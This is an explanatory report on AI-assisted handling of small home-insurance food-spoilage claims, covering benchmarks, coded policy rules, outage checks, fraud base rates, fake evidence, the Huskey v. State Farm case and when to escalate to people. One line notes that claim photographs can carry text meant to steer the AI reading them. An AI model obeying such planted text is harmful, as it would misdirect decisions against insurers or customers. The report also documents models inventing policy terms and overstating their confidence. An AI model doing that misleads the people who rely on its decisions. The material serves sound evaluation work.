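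GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the claims it was later tested on, which could have given it an advantage. To check this, the researchers generated a second set with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Decision accuracy changed by no more than 1.09 percentage points for any combination of model and insurance type, so the choice of generator seems to matter little. But both sets followed the same rules and procedure, so this check can't show how the models would do on files from real customers.

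Another benchmark, InsLogicBench, which Liu and colleagues presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, tests whether models can reason from the facts of a case and the policy's clauses to a verdict on the claim. According to the comparison in *InsClaimBench*, it covers only this step and not the decision's financial consequences. A model could therefore do well on it and still deduct the wrong excess from Laura's payment.

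*An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test, INSEva, with 39,166 items drawn from sources such as professional exams and regulations. Ant Group's insurance model scored 90.14 on it, against 82.47 for the general-purpose model DeepSeek-R1. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, built both the model and the test, so these scores need outside confirmation. They are also closer to the single-rule column in the table above than to the column for complete claims. A model that answers nine out of ten exam questions correctly may still make a mistake on most claims that raise 20 questions.

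*Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested models with tools, though in simulated commercial underwriting rather than claims. Commercial underwriting is the work of deciding whether to insure a company and on what terms. The models could query a database and read the insurer's guidelines, and they had to ask a simulated underwriter for missing information. The share of correct final answers ranged from 30% to about 90% across 13 models. When the researchers counted a task as a success only if the model got it right on every one of several attempts, the results fell by about 20%. Consistency matters to insurers because two customers with the same loss should get the same answer.

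Models invented things even when they had the right documents. Two small OpenAI models asked to recommend insurance products named products missing from the guidelines 58% to 66% of the time. The researchers attribute this to general insurance knowledge the models absorbed in training. In a claims system, the equivalent mistake would be to apply a typical exclusion or excess that the customer's own policy doesn't have.

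### Dividing the work between model and code

An obvious response is to use the language model only for reading. For Laura's claim, it would extract the date, the address, the list of food and the stated cause of the power cut. Ordinary code would then look up her policy, combine the rule answers, and apply the excess and the limit. As in the older rule-based systems, the same facts would always give the same sum, and an auditor could read the code.

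Code can eliminate arithmetic errors, but *InsClaimBench* suggests that this alone would bring a limited improvement. Kimi-K2.6 made the right decision on 80.19% of claims and got both the decision and the amount right on 64.26%. Perfect arithmetic could raise the second figure by at most about 16 percentage points, and it would not correct the wrong decisions on roughly 20% of claims. The gain would probably be smaller, because some wrong amounts come from putting the wrong figure into the right formula.

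Having code combine the rule answers would also prevent a model from making a decision that contradicts them. Every claim with correct rule answers would get the correct decision, provided the experts' logic was right. GPT-5.6-Sol would gain about five percentage points. But it might lose some of the 48% of claims on which it reached the right decision despite a wrong rule answer, because the code would always apply that answer. The paper doesn't report the net effect, although the benchmark contains everything needed to calculate it. An insurer designing such a system would find that figure more useful than most of those in the table.

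Evidence from health insurance only partly supports replacing the model's judgment with coded rules. Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026), in *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, compared several ways of checking whether seven health plans covered 814 medical procedures. When GPT-4.1 read a whole plan document and decided directly, it was right 82% of the time. When a separate program first picked out the relevant passages, accuracy rose to 92%. When GPT-4.1 instead turned those passages into coded rules and the code decided, accuracy was 87%, so converting the passages into rules lost about half of the gain from finding them.

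With the coded version, a reviewer can also see which rule produced the result, and applying the rules costs almost nothing once they exist. The paper puts the cost of 11,000 procedures at 22 dollars with rules and 4,840 dollars with GPT-5-mini, the cheapest language model tested. The second figure looks far too high. It works out at 44 cents per procedure, but at the token prices quoted in the paper, the model could read ten long passages for less than one cent. Cost is probably a weaker argument for coded rules than the paper suggests, especially for an insurer with a few thousand food claims.

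In 26.5% of the errors, no rule applied, and a system can detect these cases and pass them to a person. In the other 73.5%, a wrong rule applied, typically because the model had overlooked a relevant characteristic of the procedure when it wrote the rule. Overall accuracy was 87%, so nearly 10% of all results were wrong but looked like any other result.

Kant and colleagues found that models write much better rules with an expert's help. They first asked seven models nine questions about a simplified hospital policy. Five of the models, from five different companies, missed the same two questions in all ten trials. One question was about an off-duty police officer whose son bit him. The policy excluded injuries from police service, and the models applied the exclusion because of the man's job when they should have considered what caused the injury. Asking the same model again, or another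 of the five, would not have exposed the mistake.

Six of the seven models did worse when they wrote Prolog code for the policy and the questions without guidance than when they answered directly. The researchers then gave four models an expert's list of the facts that a claim could contain, and three of the models answered all nine questions correctly in all five attempts. But on two longer sections of a real student health plan, only OpenAI's o1 did well, scoring 95% and 87%, while the other three scored between 37% and 72%.

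These models are old, and current ones would presumably write better code. The larger limitation is that the guided tests supplied the facts of each claim already in code form, so they measured how well a model can encode a policy but not how well it can read a customer's account of what happened. In the design that leaves rules and sums to code, the model's job is to do that reading, and its accuracy on property claims is largely unmeasured. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* demonstrates fact extraction mainly on medical records and leaves homeowners' claims, with their photographs and contractors' estimates, to future research.

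### Checking the rules and handling what remains

An insurer needs to encode its food cover only once, so it has time for a person to check the code carefully. The check is necessary because a mistake would affect every customer with that policy. It is manageable for a short policy, since nine true-or-false rules have 512 possible combinations of answers and a computer can run them all in an instant. A claims expert could then review the combinations that lead to a refusal, leaving out any that could not occur.

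Longer policies need a more selective method. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents one for testing whether AI agents follow written procedures, such as a company's rules for buying hardware. A language model turns each procedure into two separate formal descriptions. One is a list of checks that an agent's actions must pass, and the other is a model of which actions the procedure permits at each point. A solver, a program that searches for cases satisfying a set of logical conditions, then looks for sequences of actions that one description allows and the other forbids. The system tries to repair these mismatches automatically and asks a person only if that fails.

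For Laura's policy, the same method might reveal that the two versions of the code disagree about a power cut of exactly four hours, because one accepts it and the other requires *more than* four. Nobody has published a test of this method on insurance policies. The method can't catch an error that both versions share, and the police officer's case shows that even models from different companies can misread a clause in the same way.

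Some errors would remain even with perfect code. The model may misread the power company's notice and record a deliberate cut as a fault. The insurer may load last year's policy wording. Some terms are also hard to encode, such as a requirement that the customer take "reasonable" care to prevent the loss. If Laura kept opening the freezer during the power cut, someone would still have to decide whether that was reasonable before a true-or-false rule could be applied.

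The value of the food is a similar problem. The formula takes 250 dollars as an input, and the code would accept 450 too. A model can compare Laura's list with supermarket prices, but it can't verify that she had four kilograms of prawns in the freezer. The system should therefore be able to record a fact as "not established" and send the claim to a person. Pokharel and colleagues recommend the same when their search finds no relevant passage in the policy. If the code instead treats every missing answer as false, the insurer will refuse a customer with incomplete records when it only needed to ask her another question.

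## Confirming the event and screening for fraud

The rules in a policy produce the right payment only if the facts are right. An insurer can check Laura's power cut against records that she doesn't control. Nobody keeps a record of what was in her freezer, so for that part of the claim the insurer has to rely on her evidence and look for signs of fraud.

### Matching a claim to weather and outage records

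To check the event, a system first converts Laura's address into map coordinates and her account of the evening into a start and end time. It then searches a weather record for a storm near her house around that time, allowing for some uncertainty about when the power went out. If it has access to the power company's records, it also looks for an outage in the part of the network that supplies her house. Allianz hasn't described how Nemo does this, so its method may differ.

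Weather data often comes as a grid, with one value for each square. If the squares are 25 kilometres wide, a thunderstorm that brings down power lines in one suburb may barely change the value for its square, so the system finds no storm at Laura's address. A coarse grid can also wrongly confirm a storm, because a gale on the coast may raise the value for a square that includes calm inland streets. A weather station gives exact readings only for its own location, which may be an airport 15 kilometres away.

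Time stamps also cause errors. Many weather datasets use Coordinated Universal Time, which is ten and a half hours behind Adelaide in summer. A storm at 7 a.m. on 12 January in Adelaide appears in the data at 8:30 p.m. on 11 January. A system that compared only the dates would fail to match an honest claim to the storm.

If the policy covers any fault in the public electricity supply, such as a failed transformer, the outage record matters more than the weather, and the lack of a storm should not count against the customer.

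Outage records can also be incomplete. After a storm, a power company may need days to enter causes and correct restoration times. An agent that checks within minutes of the claim may find no outage, or one without an end time. The record may also give one restoration time for a whole street, even if one house was without power for longer because the storm tore down its own connection. Laura's house could be without power for 20 hours while the record shows that supply returned to her street after three, less than the four hours her hypothetical policy requires. Data from a smart meter at her house could show how long her power was out.

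The system should treat a missing record differently from one that contradicts the claim. If the power company confirms that Laura's house had electricity all night, a person has good reason to question her. If the company hasn't published anything yet, the system can search again the next day or ask her for any message the company sent about the outage.

Even a perfect match proves only that Laura could have lost food. If a storm cuts power to 20,000 households, all of them pass this check, including those whose freezers stayed cold.

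### Paying on the index alone

Under index-based insurance, also known as parametric insurance, the insurer pays a fixed sum when a measurement such as wind speed or the length of an outage crosses an agreed level, regardless of what the customer lost. The customer doesn't have to list her spoiled food, and she gains nothing by exaggerating her loss.

The payment can differ from the loss, a disadvantage that insurers call basis risk. Suppose 1,000 households have a policy that pays 250 dollars when the wind speed in their grid square reaches 90 kilometres an hour. A storm brings winds of that speed to 600 of them, and 150 of the 600 lose food. A fallen power line causes 30 of the other 400 to lose food. The insurer pays out 150,000 dollars, but 112,500 of it goes to households that lost nothing, and the 30 households that lost food outside the trigger area receive no payment.

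An index tied more closely to the loss, such as an outage of at least 12 hours at the customer's own address, would reduce both errors, but the insurer would still pay customers whose freezers were empty. Nemo instead bases the payment on the customer's own loss.

### From warning signs to a score

The system usually starts fraud screening by checking whether the claimant is the policyholder, whether the bank account is hers, when she bought the policy and what she has claimed before. An insurer may also compare the claim with outside data. TechRadar's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'* reports that Zurich's British business combines the national company register, data from the credit agency Equifax, industry intelligence and a shared register of insurance fraud.

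The system can also compare photographs across claims. An exact digital fingerprint finds identical files but misses a copy if even one pixel has changed. A perceptual fingerprint, which summarizes the pattern of light and dark, can match a copy that has been resized or slightly cropped. Other programs look for links between claims that seem unrelated, such as a shared phone number, device or bank account.

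Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A customer who bought her policy a week before the storm may have just moved in. Two flatmates with separate policies may photograph the same freezer, and a couple may share a bank account. The system therefore combines the signs into a risk score, and a person investigates claims that score above a threshold set by the insurer. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest customers.

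Allianz uses a tool of this kind, called Incognito, in its British commercial business. According to AI Tech Trend's *AI Innovations at Allianz* (2026), the tool learns from past claims, flags suspicious new ones for experts and saved £37.7 million in the first half of 2024. The article doesn't report how many honest claims the tool flagged.

### Why most flagged customers can be honest

Suppose an insurer screens 10,000 claims, of which 5% are fraudulent. Its screening system catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. These rates are invented, but they would seem good to a prospective buyer.

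The system catches 400 of the 500 fraudulent claims, but it also flags 475 of the 9,500 honest ones. Of the 875 customers it flags, 54% are honest. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 19 to 1, so a small error rate on honest claims produces many false alarms.

The result depends heavily on how common fraud is. In the table, the system's accuracy stays the same and only the share of fraudulent claims changes.

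| Fraudulent share of 10,000 claims | Fraudulent claims caught | Honest claims flagged | Honest share of flagged claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 86% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 54% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 36% |

No insurer has published the share of food claims that are fraudulent. SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat* (2026), a press release from an analytics company that sells anti-fraud tools, puts fraud in about one in ten property and casualty losses. That figure covers many kinds of insurance, and a loss that "includes fraud" may be a real loss with an inflated bill. An outage check that works well should remove some invented claims before fraud screening begins. This lowers the fraudulent share of the remaining claims, so a larger proportion of the customers flagged by the screening will be honest.

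The insurer can raise the threshold for flagging a claim. If the system then caught 60% of the fraudulent claims and flagged 1% of the honest ones, it would flag 300 fraudulent claims and 95 honest ones, so 24% of flagged customers would be honest. At 250 dollars per claim, the additional 100 missed frauds would cost 25,000 dollars, but 380 fewer honest customers would face an investigation.

Insurers should therefore treat a flag only as a reason to investigate. SAS describes a screening product whose risk score supports automatic approval, human review or rejection. Rejecting claims on the score alone would be hard to defend at the error rates in the example, because more than half of the rejected customers would be honest.

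The same caution applies to insurers' announcements. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports that an AI tool at the reinsurer Swiss Re produced over 1,000 fraud alerts in its first year. In the example, only 400 of the system's 875 alerts would be real frauds.

Insurers also have trouble measuring the 80%, because undetected fraud looks like any other paid claim. They can estimate the real rate only by investigating some claims that the system did not flag.

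### Fabricated photographs and receipts

Image generators have made false evidence for small losses much easier to produce. IT-Online's *A new fraud threat for insurers* (2026) describes two fake demonstration images from SAS, one of a small crack in a coffee table and the other of a coffee stain on a chair. SAS also says one of its insurance customers asked for help with a surge in fraudulent receipt images, but gives no number. For a food claim, a fraudster would need only a picture of a full freezer and a supermarket receipt.

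Insurers believe that such fraud is growing, but published counts of it are much less clear than their warnings. *AI-assisted fraud is surging, and insurers are scrambling to keep up* (Insurance Business, October 2026) reported warnings from executives that AI-generated claims were outpacing the industry's defences. A week later, the same outlet's *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026) described a joint response by Australian insurers to doctored photographs and invented paperwork.

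| Source of the figure | Count | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zurich UK, reported by TechRadar | AI involved in 1 in 5 fake claims; 4,359 fraudulent claims in 12 months | Motor, property and casualty claims that Zurich identified as fraudulent |
| Aviva, 2025 | More than 18,400 claims worth £233 million | "Suspect" claims across all its brands, including Direct Line |
| Association of British Insurers, 2024, reported by AI Tech Trend | More than 98,400 claims, up 12% | "Fraud-related" claims across the industry |

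Of the three figures, only Zurich's measures how often AI was involved. One in five of 4,359 claims would be about 870. However, TechRadar doesn't explain whether a claim counts when the customer has edited one document or only when they have invented the whole incident. The average fraudulent claim was worth about £25,000, so Zurich's total consists mostly of claims quite different from those for spoiled food.

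The Aviva figures come from LBC's *Bogus insurance claims worth £233m detected by Aviva in 2025*. Aviva says that AI-generated images and manipulated documents are increasing, particularly in motor insurance, but it doesn't say how many it has found. The £233m total was a record partly because it included Direct Line for the first time. None of these figures shows how many small property claims contain fabricated evidence.

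In Verisk's survey report *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* (2026), 36% of consumers said they would consider digitally altering a claim image or document, and 99% of insurers said they had encountered altered documents. Verisk sells fraud tools to insurers. Neither figure measures how often claims are altered, because a person who would consider altering a picture may never do it, and an insurer that has seen one altered invoice in a year is counted in the 99%.

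### What detectors and signed records can establish

A detector looks for traces that editing or generation leaves in a file, such as noise that differs between parts of the picture. On a receipt, it can also read the text and check whether the prices add up. The SAS product combines both methods. The company's feature list includes risk scores, visual explanations and monitoring dashboards, but no error rates.

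Evidence about how well people spot fake photographs is no better. SAS says that small changes often escape the human eye. In a survey it ran with the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, no insurance respondent was more than moderately confident of being prepared for AI fraud, but the survey didn't measure how accurately they detect it. A useful test would compare adjusters and detectors on the same photographs from real claims, each known to be genuine or fake, after email and messaging apps had compressed them. No insurer or vendor named here has published such a test.

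Even a good detector can flag more genuine photographs than fake ones when fakes are rare. If 1% of 10,000 photographs were fabricated, and a detector caught 90% of those and flagged 2% of the genuine ones, it would flag 90 fakes and 198 genuine photographs. A detector could also correctly identify an edited photograph when there was no fraud. Verisk notes that people use AI tools to adjust lighting or repair a blurry image, and a customer who brightens a dark picture of her freezer may not intend to deceive anyone.

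Sarah Durkin, who directs investigations at the British claims firm Woodgate & Clark, is already worried that genuine claim footage is being dismissed as AI-generated (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*). Honest customers have little defence, because they can't easily prove that a photograph is real.

Provenance records could help an insurer check where a photo came from. Under the technical standard C2PA, a camera or editing program can attach a cryptographically signed record to a picture. The record can show which device or program produced the file and what edits followed, and the signature makes any later change detectable. An intact record from a trusted camera is good evidence that the file came from that camera.

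A signed record attached to a photograph doesn't prove that the loss happened. Someone could use a camera that creates these records to photograph a fake picture on a screen, a neighbour's freezer or unspoiled food. A missing record also proves very little, because many devices don't create one and some apps remove it when a customer sends a picture. An insurer that treated every unsigned photograph as suspicious would mostly flag people with older phones.

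For food claims, records held by someone other than the claimant are often better evidence than a photograph. A store's loyalty card records, for example, may show what the claimant bought. Even an otherwise genuine photograph can contain text meant to steer the AI that reads it.

### The allegation of unequal scrutiny in *Huskey v. State Farm*

The false alarms may also affect some groups more than others. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, made this the central allegation of a lawsuit she filed against the US insurer State Farm in December 2022. Riian Wynn, another Black homeowner, later joined the lawsuit.

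The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that since at least 2018 State Farm has used algorithms to sort home claims, sending simple ones to quick payment and giving more scrutiny to those that look complex or possibly fraudulent. According to the complaint, this sorting leaves Black customers with more paperwork and longer waits. The plaintiffs argue disparate impact, meaning that a policy neutral on its face harms one group more than another, and don't accuse State Farm of intending to discriminate.

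A model can do this without being given anyone's race, because other data, such as a postcode, may correlate with it. The complaint also describes a feedback loop. Suppose two neighbourhoods each file 1,000 claims, and 5% are fraudulent in both. Investigators check 200 random claims in the first and 100 in the second, so they find about ten frauds in the first and five in the second. A model trained on these records would rate the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and the insurer would send even more investigators there.

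The plaintiffs' main statistical evidence is a 2021 YouGov survey of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm customers in six Midwestern states.

| Experience with a claim | White respondents | Black respondents | Probability of the gap arising by chance, according to the complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment within a month | 39% | 30% | Under 5% |
| Request for additional paperwork | 46% | 64% | Under 1% |
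| Three or more interactions with staff | 49% | 58% | Under 10% |

The gap in paperwork is the most convincing result. If the survey were a simple random sample, the true difference would probably be between 9 and 27 percentage points. The third result is weaker, and its two answer groups as given in the complaint, "one-to-three" and "three or more" interactions, overlap at three.

The survey can't show what caused the gap between Black and white customers. The two groups may have had different kinds of damage or lived in areas with different storms, and it is unclear from the complaint whether the analysis adjusted for this. Human adjusters could also have produced the gap without any algorithm.

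Wynn's own case avoids some of these problems. The same storm tore the roof membrane off her townhouse and the three attached to it. A white neighbour, also a State Farm customer, filed a claim on the same day for similar damage. According to the complaint, Wynn's claim took about three months longer, required more documents and inspections, and brought her less coverage, though a comparison of two neighbours can't establish a pattern.

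In its motion to dismiss, State Farm (2023) objected that the plaintiffs had alleged only an "unspecified combination" of tools that "somehow" affected Black customers. It also criticised the survey's answer categories and said the survey might not have adjusted for other factors. In the *Joint Initial Status Report* (2023), the company added that it had not screened either woman's claim for fraud. If so, their experiences are weak evidence about a fraud score, although the lawsuit also concerns tools that sort claims by complexity. Courthouse News quotes the company as saying that it is committed to treating all customers with fairness and respect.

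In September 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed two of the plaintiffs' legal theories but let a third proceed under the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination. She found the alleged connection between the algorithms and the disparities plausible (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2023). At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling isn't a finding that State Farm discriminated.

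Clearinghouse's docket for *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* includes a February 2024 order in which a magistrate judge wrote that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether any of the tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He told the parties to identify the tools before examining any effects. The complaint had named several candidates, including a product that State Farm has said it licenses to search claim text for signs of fraud.

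In January 2025, another magistrate judge granted State Farm's request for a protective order and largely denied the plaintiffs' request to compel more disclosure (*Notification of Docket Entry*, 2025). The parties were still exchanging evidence on 19 February 2026, the date of the latest status on Clearinghouse. The court had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action, and nobody had proved or disproved the central allegation.

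Mahon Scoles (2026), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, argues that the ordinary rules of US civil procedure are adequate for getting evidence on AI in such cases, so worries about this are overstated. She thinks plaintiffs face greater obstacles in getting the facts they need before they can sue and in a disagreement among appeals courts that could narrow disparate-impact claims. *Huskey* provides limited support for her first point. The plaintiffs have obtained some disclosure, but more than three years after they sued, the public record still doesn't show how State Farm sorts its claims.

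The alleged harm is mostly delay and extra work, so it is relevant to small claims. An insurer that automates payments and leaves every refusal to a person can still cause this harm by sending one group's claims to human review more often. To notice the problem, the insurer would have to compare waiting times and document requests between groups, as well as refusals.

### Small losses and cheap repetition

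Checking flagged claims by hand can cost more than it saves when each loss is small. In the first base-rate example, with claims of 250 dollars, catching 400 false claims saves 100,000 dollars. If a claims handler who costs 60 dollars an hour spends an hour on each of the 875 flagged claims, the checks cost 52,500 dollars. At two hours each, they cost 105,000 dollars, more than the saving even if the handler always reaches the right conclusion. These figures leave out the delay for the 475 honest customers whose claims were flagged. SAS advises insurers to concentrate on the biggest cases and avoid alienating trusted customers.

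This reasoning assumes that false claims come from separate people who each try once. Someone who used to forge receipts by hand can now generate hundreds, each with a different shop and date. Durkin (2026), in *How AI is changing insurance fraud and the ways investigators catch it*, warns that criminals fabricate identities as well as evidence. If an insurer pays every claim under 500 dollars without a check, a group that discovers the limit can claim 490 dollars under many names and do so again after the next storm.

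To repeat a false claim under many identities, however, a group needs a separate policy for each one, since food cover normally comes with a home policy. Each identity also needs at least one premium payment, an address inside the blackout and a bank account. A group that files 400 claims will probably reuse some accounts, devices or pictures. Comparing these details across all claims costs the insurer very little, and honest customers need not do anything unless the system finds a match. The threat of repetition is therefore a good reason to compare every small claim with the others, but not to demand more documents from every customer.

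An insurer can't detect a real customer exaggerating a real loss by checking outage records or links between claims. If 36% of claimants, the share in Verisk's survey who would consider altering evidence, each added 100 dollars to a food claim, the insurer would overpay by 360,000 dollars across 10,000 claims. That is nearly three times what it would lose to 500 invented claims of 250 dollars each. The real figure is surely lower, since many people who would consider altering evidence would never do it. An insurer could remove the incentive to exaggerate by paying a fixed allowance for every confirmed outage, but customers with full freezers would then receive less than they lost.

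## When a claim goes to a person, and whether the review works

A fraud flag is only one reason for an AI agent to stop and pass a claim to a person. The insurer has to set the full list of reasons in advance, because the list determines which customers get an answer within hours and which wait in a queue. The seven reasons below would suit a food claim like Laura's.

| Ground | How it could arise | What the person should do |
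| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | Laura claims 650 dollars, and the system's limit is 500 | Ask about the expensive items |
| Low confidence | A record says "mains fault" without saying whether the fault was in the street or in her house | Read the record and call the power company |
| Conflicting evidence | She reports 20 hours without power, and the outage record shows three | Ask for her smart-meter data |
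| Fraud flag | Another claimant gave the same bank account | Find out whether the two live together |
| Signs of hardship | She writes that she can't afford to replace the food | Call her and speed up the payment |
| Customer's request | She asks to speak to someone | Speak to her |
| Proposed refusal or reduction | The agents find that the power company cut the supply on purpose | Check the exclusion and its exception, then decide |

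Ordinary code can enforce four of these grounds: the amount, the fraud score, the customer's request and the proposed refusal. Low confidence, conflicting evidence and hardship depend at least partly on what a language model notices in the file. For hardship, asking directly on the claim form is more reliable than having a model infer it from Laura's tone.

Singh and Bhowmick (2026), in *Governing the Edge*, built a similar division into a prototype for commercial insurance underwriting. Code checks each application against a set of strict rules. An application goes to a person if it breaks one of these rules, however confident the system is, or if the system's confidence falls below 0.80. On 20 synthetic test cases, the code enforced the strict rules correctly every time, but the system as a whole decided only 70% of cases correctly. The errors were concentrated in the rules that call for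 judgment.

Allianz uses several of these grounds in its German pet insurance, where the system sends uncertain cases to staff and customers can always reach a human contact. In 2025, it processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically, so about half still needed a person at some point. Allianz doesn't publish how many claims go to a person on each ground.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth its cost when the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than that cost. If *p* is the chance that the system's proposal is wrong, *r* the share of errors that reviewers catch, *L* the cost of an uncaught error and *c* the cost of a review, the condition is *p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, which gives a threshold of *p* > *c* / (*r* × *L*).

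The figures in this table are illustrative. A review takes 20 minutes and costs 20 Australian dollars, at the 60 dollars an hour assumed earlier.

| Error | Cost of the error | Threshold if reviewers catch every error | Threshold if they catch half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overpayment | 250 dollars | 8% | 16% |
| Wrongful refusal | 1,500 dollars | 1.3% | 2.7% |

The 1,500 dollars includes the 250 that the insurer owes Laura, the time she spends arguing, the hardship, and the cost of handling a complaint. Laura bears much of this loss. An insurer that counted only its own expenses could conclude that refusals need no review, since it keeps the 250 dollars whenever a customer gives up. The rule protects customers only if the insurer includes their losses in *L*.

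Reviewing proposed refusals stops being worthwhile only if the system is wrong on fewer than about one in 75, and few systems could meet that threshold. The models in *InsClaimBench* made the wrong decision on roughly 16% to 28% of property claims, although food claims are simpler. An insurer can therefore send every proposed refusal to a person without estimating the system's confidence in each one. The case for reviewing payments is weaker, but at the benchmark's error rates most of them would deserve a review too. An insurer can justify dropping that review only after measuring a much lower error rate on its own claims.

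*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for cases where escalation always resolves the problem. A system should escalate when its confidence falls below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. For the overpayment above, that threshold is 92%. By this formula, Singh and Bhowmick's cut-off of 0.80 would suit errors that cost five times as much as a review.

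Reviewers also make mistakes. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a study of automated decisions in legal cases, warns that handing a case to a person is not guaranteed to improve the decision. Suppose reviewers catch every overpayment but also turn 2% of correct payments into wrongful refusals. If each wrongful refusal costs 1,500 dollars, the threshold for reviewing a payment rises from 8% to about 18%. An insurer could reduce this risk by asking a second person to confirm any change from payment to refusal.

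Reviews cost less when staff are shown which details to check. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated checks on US food assistance payments before the money goes out. Staff searched cases that a statistical model rated as risky, either with or without AI flags pointing to specific discrepancies, such as a wage that didn't match the payslip. Using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with flags.

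Much of that advantage comes from the simulation's assumptions. Checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while an unguided check of one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. Nobody has measured these rates for a working AI system, though in a case study that Chohlas-Wood cites, experienced caseworkers could check a household's income in under five minutes. At 60 dollars an hour, a five-minute check of Laura's claim would cost 5 dollars, and the threshold for an overpayment would fall to 2%. Such a check would miss anything outside its scope, just as the flags in the simulation could not reveal income that an applicant never reported.

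### Can a model's confidence set the threshold?

Applying the rule requires an estimate of the chance that a particular proposal is wrong. One source is the language model itself, which can give a percentage chance that its answer is right. This percentage is usable only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the answers given a 90% chance are right.

Language models tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly released in 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models' confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. If the same nine-point gap applied to claims, a system that paid whenever its confidence was at least 92% would be wrong on up to 17% of the claims right at that threshold, about twice the intended 8%.

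The gap also varied with difficulty. Most models were underconfident on easy tests, but on the hardest questions in a test about life expectancy, they gave an average confidence of 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%. An insurer using such scores would send too many simple claims to people and too few difficult ones.

Newer models aren't always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them on the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Five models did worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, while the more recent but smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The single human tester scored 0.105. The questions included a word from a Harry Potter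 chapter and the colour of a kiosk in Madrid, so the scores don't transfer directly to claims, but they show that an insurer can't assume a model is well calibrated just because it is new.

Even a calibrated score can be useless for choosing which claims to review. A system that is right on 95% of claims and always reports 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no way to find the 5% with errors. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found a similar problem in a small model answering questions about short texts. Across 10,705 answers, the model's own scores took only eight values. Their average calibration error was low, but they barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A separate program trained on the model's internal signals separated them much better, although its raw scores were less well calibrated.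 Poor calibration is easier to fix because an insurer can adjust the scores afterwards, but adjusting them can't separate right and wrong answers that received the same score.

Models' confidence scores often bunch at the top. According to *Beveridge* (2026), a paper by developers of a competing kind of model, general language models gave the same maximum confidence score to between 23% and 67% of their answers, and no threshold can separate answers with identical scores. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) tested models that mark students' answers. With errors limited to 5%, only about 11% to 20% of the marks qualified for automation, even in the best runs. An insurer that set a similar limit might still have to send most claims to people.

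A model's confidence score depends partly on how the insurer asks for it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that models' confidence was up to 26% higher for their own answers than for identical answers presented as a user's. Presenting the model's answer as if a user had written it reduced the overconfidence. This method is simple and worth trying, but the insurer still has to compare the scores with the correct outcomes of its own claims. It can group several thousand past claims by the model's confidence, find the share of correct decisions in each group, and use that share in place of the original score.

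An insurer should compare an agent's estimates of its own accuracy with its actual accuracy separately for each type of claim. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often the models escalated. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Its estimate was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of online comments.

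The same experiments are a good reason to keep the threshold in ordinary code, which can compare two numbers without error. When the researchers left the choice to the models, GPT-5-mini escalated half its cases when the expected accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Telling GPT-5-mini the relative costs and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct escalation choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. It still got about one choice in eight wrong, even though the prompt included the expected accuracy.

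None of these tests used real property claims. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* lists when confidence scores should trigger human oversight as an open research question. Until insurers publish results from real property claims, it is safer to send claims to a person on fixed grounds, such as the amount and the proposed outcome, than on a model's confidence score.

### How well people check an AI's proposals

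The formula also depends on *r*, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, lowers *r*. No published experiment measures this with adjusters and food claims, but courts do comparable work.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant for debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). When a defendant doesn't respond, staff check whether the creditor's documents meet a list of legal requirements, much as an adjuster checks a claim against a policy. The files average about 55 pages. For each requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to the passages it relied on.

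The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly gave some of them the assistant, and had each student review 12 cases in up to ten minutes each. Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with about 88% for the others, and spent 26% less time on each. This is good evidence that AI can help find facts scattered across long documents.

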